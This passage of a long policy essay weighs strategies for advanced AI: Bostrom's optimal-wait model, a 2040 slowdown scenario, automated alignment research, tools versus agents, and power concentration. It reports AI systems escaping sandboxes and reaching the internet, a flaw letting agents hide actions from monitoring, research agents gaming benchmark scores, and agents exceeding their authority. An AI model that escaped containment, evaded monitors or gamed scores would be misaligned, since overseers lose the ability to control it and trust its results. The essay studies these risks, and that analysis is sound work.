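Critics on online forums have pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. By his first formula, it would then be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the formula shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. That is a fair defence of the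 mathematics, but it means that the 97% figure isn't enough to decide whether to build superintelligence.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of the population. His model instead uses 2.5%, the constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average, but real death rates are low for the young and rise steeply with age. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.76% lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to about 20. Twenty years is probably too long, since today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but the simplification clearly makes a large difference to the best wait.

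Progress in medicine could justify an even longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Someone who wants more time for safety work could therefore fund research on ageing.

### What OpenAI learned from its pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, for much shorter periods than these models suggest. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety. An unreleased model had escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, part of the training stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

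Some gaps remained after that pause. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October.

OpenAI used the second pause to test its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws, restricted network access and improved its monitoring.

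OpenAI learned from an experiment that needed capable agents, not simply from the passage of time. This supports Bostrom's view that safety work goes faster once developers have a powerful system to study. But the published findings are about containment. They show how a model might get out, and reveal much less about why it would try or what it would do with more freedom.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

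OpenAI also decided for itself when to slow down and speed up again. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator acting for society makes that decision, because the company has a reason to go too fast.

### A slowdown until 2040

In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

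The plan relies on an agreement that each country can verify. Axios' *First look* describes several companies in several countries scaling up slowly and sharing everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains the purpose of the openness: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The extra decade is for solving alignment and distributing AI's power, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

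A ten-year delay is closer to Bostrom's view than it seems. His formula gives a wait of 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, although developers would then go ahead with a 19% risk of extinction. Much of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be at first and how quickly safety work would help. Bostrom would also have developers do most of their waiting once they have the capability, whereas the AI Futures Project wants them to approach it gradually.

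Even this slowdown would be fast by ordinary standards. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would be "roughly doubling every year", and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Researchers would have more time to study superintelligence before it arrived, but societies would still have very little time to learn to live with the AI they already had.

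A fixed date would also be a poor substitute for evidence. If researchers solved alignment in 2033, waiting until 2040 would waste seven years, and if they still hadn't solved it by 2040, the date would be no reason to go ahead. In the agreement Planned Obsolescence describes, the two countries would take as long as they needed to become confident that their systems were safe, so the limit on their speed would depend more on evidence than on a date.

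### The costs of slowing down

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 8 percentage points to save more of the people alive today than would die because of it. Reducing the risk from 50% to 19% would easily be enough, but a reduction from 5% to 1% would be too small. Someone who thinks superintelligence is already fairly safe can therefore oppose a long delay without being reckless about other people's lives. Giving weight to future generations would make a smaller reduction worthwhile.

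Semafor reports that accelerationists have criticised the plan for 2040 because they reject the premise that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that people have to avoid the risks if they want to benefit from the growth. His argument only requires disaster to be likely enough to justify the delay, not inevitable.

Rivals are a harder problem, because a slower company may lose its place to a faster one. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are a few months at most. A government could impose a longer pause on all the companies in its country, but it might exempt its armed forces, and development could move abroad. An international agreement would reduce these problems if inspectors could enforce it, but countries might secretly cheat or let a temporary ban become permanent.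 Kokotajlo's group recognises the political difficulties, which Axios lists as a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an American administration that has only recently taken an interest in AI safety.

A badly designed pause can also leave people knowing less. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while developers stop building new systems, the first system after the pause may be much more capable than the last one before it, and nobody will have experience with the systems in between. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when they would have a more capable system to study.

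## Build first the AI that helps people handle later AI

Slowing down gives people more time to prepare for advanced AI, but AI tools could also help them get more done in the time they have. One rule is therefore to speed up the development of AI that helps people foresee problems, reach agreements and do safety research. Another is to delay AI that automates AI research by designing and training its own successors, because it could make all the later problems arrive sooner.

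The rule matters because people don't think any faster when technology speeds up. An AI adviser could do some of the reading, checking and bargaining for them.

### Three clusters of applications

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, divides the most promising applications into three clusters:

- *Epistemic applications* help people see what is coming and what they could do about it. AI could forecast new technologies, check facts, or help with moral questions that people might otherwise get badly wrong.
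- *Coordination applications* help groups make agreements and keep them. An automated negotiator could compare far more possible deals than diplomats have time for. An AI arms inspector could report whether a country was complying without leaking anything else it saw.
- *Risk-targeted applications* work on one particular danger. Examples are AI that does alignment research, protects models from theft or detects a new virus early enough to contain it.

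People have to recognise a problem, agree on a response and then carry it out, and each cluster helps with one of these steps.

Some of these tools could also do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a clique take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to issue credible threats, or lock in important choices before people are wise enough to make them.

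Epistemic tools have a different problem, which is that informing people takes much the same skill as swaying them. To explain a forecast well to a minister, an AI system needs to track what she already believes, which objections she will raise and what would change her mind. Anyone who wanted to mislead her would need the same information. A good track record doesn't remove the danger. A system could be accurate on a thousand questions that anyone can check and biased on the one its developer cares about, and its accuracy on the others would make the minister more likely to believe the biased answer.

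### How to bring an application forward

Outsiders have little influence over how quickly general models improve, but they can shorten the delay between a model becoming good enough for a task and people using it for that task. Forethought suggests several ways to do this.

One way to get these tools sooner is to supply data. Models learn faster from good examples and reliable scoring, which many useful tasks lack. A funder who wanted AI to catch bad decisions could collect a set of known mistakes. Researchers who wanted to automate their own field could save the working notes and conversations they normally throw away. For negotiation, the most useful step might be a benchmark that scores the quality of a deal, and offering a prize for the best one might achieve more than writing one. Funders can also pay for software that gets better results from an existing model on a particular task,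 though the next model may make it obsolete.

Another way to do this is to influence who gets computing power. Once AI systems do much of the research, a field's progress will depend heavily on how many of them it can run. Company leaders and governments could therefore decide in advance to give safety research an early share of computing power.

The last is to remove obstacles to adoption, such as poor interfaces, weak privacy or a lack of trust. Rules can be obstacles too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster analysis of the trial would not have shortened the notice period.

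Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on applications like these, and that the right share could later exceed half. These figures are guesses, and they depend on whether the tools can be built early enough.

### Whether the tools can arrive early enough

Forethought thinks people might bring an important application forward by only weeks or months if it has obvious commercial value, or by many months or even years if companies neglect it. It doesn't expect anyone to gain decades. Even a few months could be enough for a protection to be ready before the danger it is meant for.

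The main difficulty is that most of these tools run on general models. By the time a model can give good strategic advice, it may also be good at AI research. William MacAskill hopes to avoid this with systems that are superhuman only in useful areas such as forecasting or policy analysis, just as chess programs are superhuman only at chess. But a chess program gets a definite result after every game and can play millions of games against itself. Developers have to wait a year to score a one-year forecast. They may never be able to score advice on a treaty, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had acted differently. A system can quickly build a record on questions that resolve within weeks, but that record is weak evidence of how well it can forecast for technologies that don't exist yet.

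*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI is most likely to advance quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as improving algorithms, writing software and doing mathematics. If so, AI will by default become good at AI research before judgement, the opposite of the order the rule recommends. That makes early work on judgement more valuable but less likely to succeed.

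### What automated safety researchers have achieved

The best evidence comes from safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weak model trains a stronger one. Humans may one day have to train AI smarter than themselves in much the same way. Scores run from 0, if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reaches its full potential.

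Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. But when Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner took on more practical problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and worked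 for up to 48 hours. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues kept another hidden.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

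That comparison favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable. The cost difference is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150.

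The methods may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

In the test most relevant to later AI, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, raising its alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. This was much better than April's failure at production scale, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

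These experiments show that AI can already speed up work on failures that people know how to measure. An agent has nothing to optimize if nobody has written a benchmark for the failure. Even with a benchmark, agents may raise the score without solving the problem. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often re-running the same method to get a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

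### MacAskill's selective restriction

Many proposals for international control would put all AI training above a certain amount of computing power under a single international project. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill objects that this would block the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that meet two conditions:

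1. The run uses more than a set amount of computing power.
2. It aims to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

He singles out automated AI research because he thinks most of the other dangers follow from it. Once AI can do all of this research, he expects extremely fast progress. Developers could then move quickly from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence, governments would have little time to respond to other new technologies, and a company or country with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage.

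Governments would encourage all helpful developments through grants, prizes and *advance market commitments*, which are promises to buy a product that meets a set standard if someone makes it. MacAskill thinks companies would accept this more readily than a general ban, because they could still do advanced research and profit from it. Other countries would also have less reason to race if they could use most of the resulting AI. He would even want rivals to have AI that finds good agreements, since both sides gain from a deal.

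The restriction could work in two ways. A government could require companies to get permission for every large training run, and grant it only if they accepted oversight and promised not to improve the automation of AI research. Or it could let them train without permission, but make it a crime if the resulting system meaningfully improved that automation. The first version restricts more harmless work, while the second makes it more likely that a company builds a dangerous system.

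MacAskill thinks either version is enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could work inside these companies or test their models repeatedly during training. Offenders could go to prison or lose the right to train models. He compares the offence to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it.

A reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research, and the commercial facts support that doubt. Software engineering is a key part of AI research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure that AI generates half of the company's new code. A model that writes excellent software for a bank can probably write software for training models too. A strict rule would therefore ban one of the industry's most valuable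 products, while a loose one would let much of the automation continue. The value of that product also weakens MacAskill's argument that companies would have little reason to cheat.

Regulators would also have to keep lowering the computing threshold. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, developers each year need only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, after three years a company could train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of the original amount. Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring more and more companies under inspection. MacAskill himself mentions another gap, which is that outsiders might train a permitted model further until it had prohibited abilities.

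The restriction also covers automated safety research, the best-supported application of the rule, because the agents that worked on deception and sycophancy were doing machine-learning research. Under MacAskill's plan, the international project could still build such agents, but a company that wanted its own might have to do without them.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

The case for holding back automated AI research is strongest if it would lead to *self-sustaining acceleration*. Cunningham and colleagues use this term for AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Automating all the research would not guarantee this, since new ideas might become harder to find or experiments might need more chips. In their model, it happens if:

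Return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the first factor at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at about 6.5. The second factor therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

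Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the effect of capability on research appears to be growing.

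Their conclusion depends on rough numbers. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below 9%. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for settling whether the acceleration has begun.

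Other signs are also hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows heavy use, but not how much it improved OpenAI's models. When Anthropic compared choices about what to do next in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

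An acceleration could also be brief. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then depend on parts of the work where AI helps less. Or AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. People would have more powerful AI in some fields, but no better advice about how to handle it.

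### Can safety research speed up on its own?

Ideally, researchers would automate safety research but not capability research. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehaviour. Anthropic similarly says alignment problems are often "fuzzier" than capability problems. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each solution could take far longer than the 30-minute training runs in the August experiment.

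The key factor is how much AI speeds up research on protections relative to research on dangerous capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI's help a dangerous capability is three years away and the protection against it is four.

| Capability research | Safety research | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 3 years | 4 years | 1 year |
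| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 1.5 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| Four times as fast | Twice as fast | 9 months | 2 years | 15 months |
| Twice as fast | Four times as fast | 1.5 years | 1 year | None |

Speeding up safety and capability research equally shortens the dangerous period but doesn't remove it. To have the protection ready in time, safety research would have to speed up by at least a third more than capability research. Even that would not be enough if governments also needed a fixed six months to adopt the protection.

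Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps safety teams more or less than other teams. They suggest that companies survey staff on both kinds of team about how much time AI saves them, and compare AI's performance on safety and capability tasks. Surveys are cheap, but people often misjudge their own productivity. Controlled trials comparing humans, AI and the two together would be more reliable but much more expensive.

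Even good measurements would not separate the two kinds of research completely. The agents in the August experiment searched for training methods that raised certain scores. With different benchmarks, much the same system could search for methods that made a model more capable. A laboratory can't easily build an AI researcher that can do only safety work, but it can decide how much computing power its AI researchers get for each purpose. It can't make that decision for anyone else who has a similar model.

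### Whether it is already too late

The argument that it is too late for a ban starts with how widely people already use these systems. In a 2025 survey cited by Chan and colleagues, 47% of software developers used AI tools every day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. On this view, a ban would come after the capability already existed, and regulators would be trying to take away tools that millions of people rely on.

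People on the other side can point out that AI research still needs human judgement and enormous amounts of computing power, both of which governments can regulate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the research AI could do from the research it does, since regulation might keep people doing research after AI can replace them. They also note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In an August 2025 study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave it 8%. But those forecasts are older than most of the evidence for a stronger feedback loop.

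It seems too late to withhold AI that helps people write code for training models, but laboratories can still limit what AI does without people. They can decide how many autonomous researchers to run, which experiments need a person's approval and whether an AI system may start a large training run. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can stop even its most important training for a while. Rules about use also avoid having to define which models can do AI research, because an inspector can check who approved a training run more easily than what a model might be able to do.

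Inspectors would need information that companies mostly keep to themselves. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up a confidential system for companies to report how they divide their computing power and how much AI takes part in their most important research decisions. They also want companies to keep lists of the actions AI systems may take without human review. If those lists grew while the number of people checking the work fell, a regulator would have a warning before the companies had automated everything.

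## Prefer tools to autonomous agents

One rule is to prefer building AI tools to building AI agents. A tool answers questions or performs limited tasks on request, while an agent plans and acts over many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Supporters of the rule think tools could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI with much less risk of humans losing control of it. Requiring a person's approval before AI starts a training run is one application of the rule.

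Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent could calculate the route the same way, but would then drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost all software, and expected the same of advanced AI.

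### Autonomy comes in degrees

Few AI products fit neatly into either category. A system becomes more of an agent as it gains any of four things:

- *Longer tasks*, so that it takes more steps before a person checks its work.
- *Freedom to choose its means*, instead of following a fixed procedure.
- *Access to the world*, such as files, bank accounts, robots or people it can send messages to.
- *Persistence*, meaning that it keeps its goals and memories from one task to the next.

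Longer tasks are riskier because small risks accumulate. Suppose an assistant has a one in a thousand chance of doing something unauthorised at each step. The chance that it does so at least once is about 2% over 20 steps and about 86% over 2,000.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It argues that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but cannot act.

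Goals are harder to identify than actions. By one definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning. A program trained only to estimate accurately whether a scan shows a tumour has no such preference, but it would gain one if its developers gave tumours twice as much weight as healthy scans. Many harmless programs therefore have goals, so an inspector would learn more from checking what a system can do, and for how long, than from checking whether it has a goal.

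### A coding assistant and an obedient client

A coding assistant that suggests one correction is a tool. If a company lets it work on a large program for three days, installing software, running tests and keeping notes, it is an agent by all four measures, even though a person chose the goal. The company could reduce the risk by confining the assistant to a copy of the program, deleting its notes afterwards and requiring an engineer's approval before any changes go live. But an engineer who sees three days of changes at once may miss something they would have noticed in an hourly check.

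An AI adviser only produces text, but if a client always follows its advice, the adviser has as much influence on the world as the client does. Branwen points out that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting the result.

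The danger that an AI adviser will mislead its client depends partly on how developers score its advice. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 to a client who followed it. The client has a 50% chance of accepting an honest description and a 90% chance of accepting one that leaves out the drawbacks. An adviser scored on results would expect 5 from the honest description and 9 from the misleading one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, would instead score the adviser on how well the plan works if the client follows it. Both descriptions then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading the client.

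This removes one reason for manipulation, but Drexler expects competition to favour advisers that tell people what they want to hear. Honest advice could also lead a client to turn the adviser into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI may be the client's most effective resource, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. To keep it as a tool, the client has to be willing to refuse that plan, which becomes less likely after years of good advice.

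### Three versions of the rule

Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, a limited budget and a deadline. Together they could do everything people want from a general agent, including developing new services. To cure cancer, for instance, different systems could model cells, design experiments and review proposals, while people allocated the money and approved the trials. Some services could be agents, but they would be stable, tested products, and none would rewrite itself to pursue an open-ended goal.

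He thinks a self-improving general agent would add too little to such a collection to justify the risk. But he sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and acknowledges that people could use the services to build such an agent. The services might also behave like an agent when they interact, even if none does so alone.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) warns specifically against systems that combine high autonomy, generality (the ability to do many kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but acts only when instructed. A system with all three properties at the level of top experts could replace people entirely, and he thinks more powerful versions would be impossible to control. The Keep the Future Human website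 presents his position as a ban on such systems until people can guarantee that they are secure.

Bengio and colleagues go further and propose a powerful system with no goals, called "Scientist AI". One part, the world model, generates theories about cause and effect and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the evidence. The other part uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If someone asked whether a drug will damage the liver, the system would give a probability and an explanation, but it would not try to get the drug approved.

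Even a forecast can change what it predicts, as when a prediction about an election influences voters. Bengio and colleagues therefore want Scientist AI to predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. They also want to use it as a *guardrail* that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

The table shows how each version would probably treat five systems.

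| System | Drexler | Aguirre | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation program | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Self-driving car | Allow | Allow | Allow if its abilities stay narrow |
| General coding agent that runs for days | Allow for a limited task | Allow if people can reliably control it | Avoid, or add a guardrail |
| General agent that outperforms experts | Avoid as unnecessary | Forbid until it is provably secure | Avoid, or add a guardrail |
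| Scientist AI with enormous computing power | Allow | Possibly forbid | Encourage |

The last row shows a real conflict. Aguirre wants hard caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and a large Scientist AI might exceed them despite having almost no autonomy. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single correct solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. Exempting the system from the caps would make sense if it stayed a tool, but the exemption would also allow a very powerful system that someone could turn into an agent.

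### Why agents might displace tools

The main objection is that tools will lose to agents in any competition. Branwen's argument has five premises:

1. People want results more than advice.
2. Waiting for human approval slows AI down, and this costs more as AI gets faster.
3. As AI improves, human checks eventually introduce more errors than they catch.
4. Being able to choose actions also makes AI more intelligent.
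5. In markets and wars, people who use the more effective system displace those who don't.

The first premise is often true. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would usually be happy not to drive. But a patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may not know which she wants until she hears the advice.

The second follows from Amdahl's law. If human approval takes up a share *h* of the time a task needs, speeding up everything else can make the task at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose staff account for half of the delay can at most double its speed, which would be a crippling disadvantage against a fully automated rival. Drexler accepts this for trading and missile defence, but argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions. If AI can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and a leader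 can choose among them in a few minutes.

For the third premise, Branwen uses a form of chess that people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the computers and picked from the moves the computers suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. But chess has an agreed way to tell who won, whereas people planning a city's railway have to decide what counts as a good result, so their involvement is part of the task.

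The fourth and most original premise is that a system can learn more if it chooses which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to try. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and superhuman level by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

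AlphaGo's self-play took place on a simulated board, so it shows that action can be valuable during training, not that the finished system needs access to the world. Developers could train a system by trial and error in a simulation, then let customers use it only for advice. The system might still not be a safe tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

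The last premise describes a pressure that people can resist. Branwen expects laws and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents in some places. But he claims the pressure will always be there, so a preference for tools needs continual support.

### Agents at work in 2026

Software development fits the prediction well. OpenAI has rapidly increased the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI, and the agents in the August alignment experiment cost far less per hour than human researchers.

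The evidence on economic return is weaker. Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Cheap work is also worth little if its results don't carry over, as happened when Anthropic tried the best method from its April experiment in production.

These AI companies are using agents on tasks that computers can mostly check. The results support the claim that agents will displace tools in programming, but they are much weaker evidence for medicine or law, where a mistake may stay hidden for years.

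Agents have also exceeded their authority, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face and the September incident in which an OpenAI model got unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's pauses after such incidents show that unauthorised actions can reduce agents' commercial advantage, but the advantage remains, and the company soon resumed training.

### Changing what pays

Supporters of tools have two main replies to the objection. One is that narrow systems can provide much of the value. Drexler points out that no single service needs every ability, and that the strongest motives for building AI, such as profit and military advantage, call for particular services rather than an agent with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can propose hypotheses and design experiments without being an agent.

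A customer may still prefer one general agent to forty specialised services. Drexler answers that another service could coordinate the rest and give the customer a single point of contact. But if that coordinator works for weeks, chooses its own methods and can call on every other service, it has most of what makes a general agent dangerous. The case for bounded services therefore depends on keeping the coordinator's tasks short and its permissions narrow, limits that competition would push companies to relax.

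The other reply is that governments can change which systems are profitable. Aguirre proposes *strict liability* for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so their developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get safe harbours, or protection from this liability.

Suppose an agent earns its developer $10 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for all the damage would choose the tool. But a developer with only $200 million could pay no more than that, so its expected cost would be at most $4 million a year, and it would choose the agent.

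Liability is therefore weakest against the worst disasters, unless governments also require insurance. Nobody could sue after human extinction. This is a reason to set rules in advance, as Aguirre proposes, including safety guarantees before development and limits built into AI chips. He thinks governments could enforce such limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Smaller systems could still act autonomously under a cap on computation, though, so regulators would also have to control what those systems may do without supervision.

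### Methods that people can inspect

If people build agents anyway, they can at least prefer kinds that are easier to inspect. This is part of differential AI development, and it is why Forethought favours scaffolded agents, whose steps people can read, over agents trained end to end. Inspectability is separate from autonomy, though. A scaffolded agent might run for a week and leave a clear record. A program that sorts X-rays may have no autonomy, yet people may be unable to tell how it reached its answer.

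People can make an AI system easier to inspect without understanding every calculation inside its neural network. Drexler suggests building AI from separate components and controlling what information each one receives, how much it can remember and whether it can change. Engineers can then test each component individually and have independent systems check the components' work for faults. Forethought adds that some methods make it easier to trace where data came from, which would help readers check an AI system's claims.

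People will use a more transparent method only if it performs well enough. Passing written notes between steps takes time and may lose useful information, whereas end-to-end training can improve the whole process at once. Forethought suggests demonstrating impressive results with safer methods, creating benchmarks that reward properties such as honesty, and encouraging customers to ask for features that those methods provide easily. A hospital might accept a slower system if its doctors could check the reasoning, but a trading firm probably wouldn't.

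Scientist AI faces the same problem, even as a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent could find ways around it. If Branwen is right that agency makes AI more intelligent, a guardrail without agency will struggle to match the agent's abilities. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing leading model, which would make this easier. But that model would already have learned to imitate people and please its users, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

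## Prefer AI that spreads power and adds to human work

Simple tools and autonomous agents can both put people out of work or help a government control its citizens. Two rules address these effects. The economic rule is to prefer AI that raises the value of human labour, and the political rule is to avoid AI that lets a few people act without the cooperation of many.

People often treat spreading power and adding to human work as one goal, but the two can conflict. A free program that prepared everyone's tax returns would take work from accountants without giving anyone power over anyone else. An assistant that helped a secret policeman search a million people's messages would add to human work by making his skills more valuable. But it would also concentrate power, because he would no longer need hundreds of colleagues, some of whom might have refused to help.

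### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to pursue machines that imitate and replace people. Workers who can be replaced lose economic and political bargaining power. The trap is that they then depend on whoever controls the machines and can't easily change anything. *Augmentation*, or AI that helps people do things they could not do before, avoids the trap because owners still need the workers, who can insist on a share of the gains.

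*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague, little tested and poorly supported by economic history, and that talk of a trap hides the possibility of democratic control over the technology. Ownership does matter, because workers who owned the machines that replaced them would lose their wages but keep an income. But they would probably have to get that ownership while employers still needed them, since afterwards they would have less bargaining power.

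### Steering innovation towards workers

A standard result in economics is that governments should let firms choose the most productive technology, then use some of the extra output to compensate the people who lose out. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, consider a government that can't make those payments but can influence which technologies firms develop, for example with taxes and subsidies. Firms choose whatever produces the most, but the government will give up some output if that moves enough income to poorer people.

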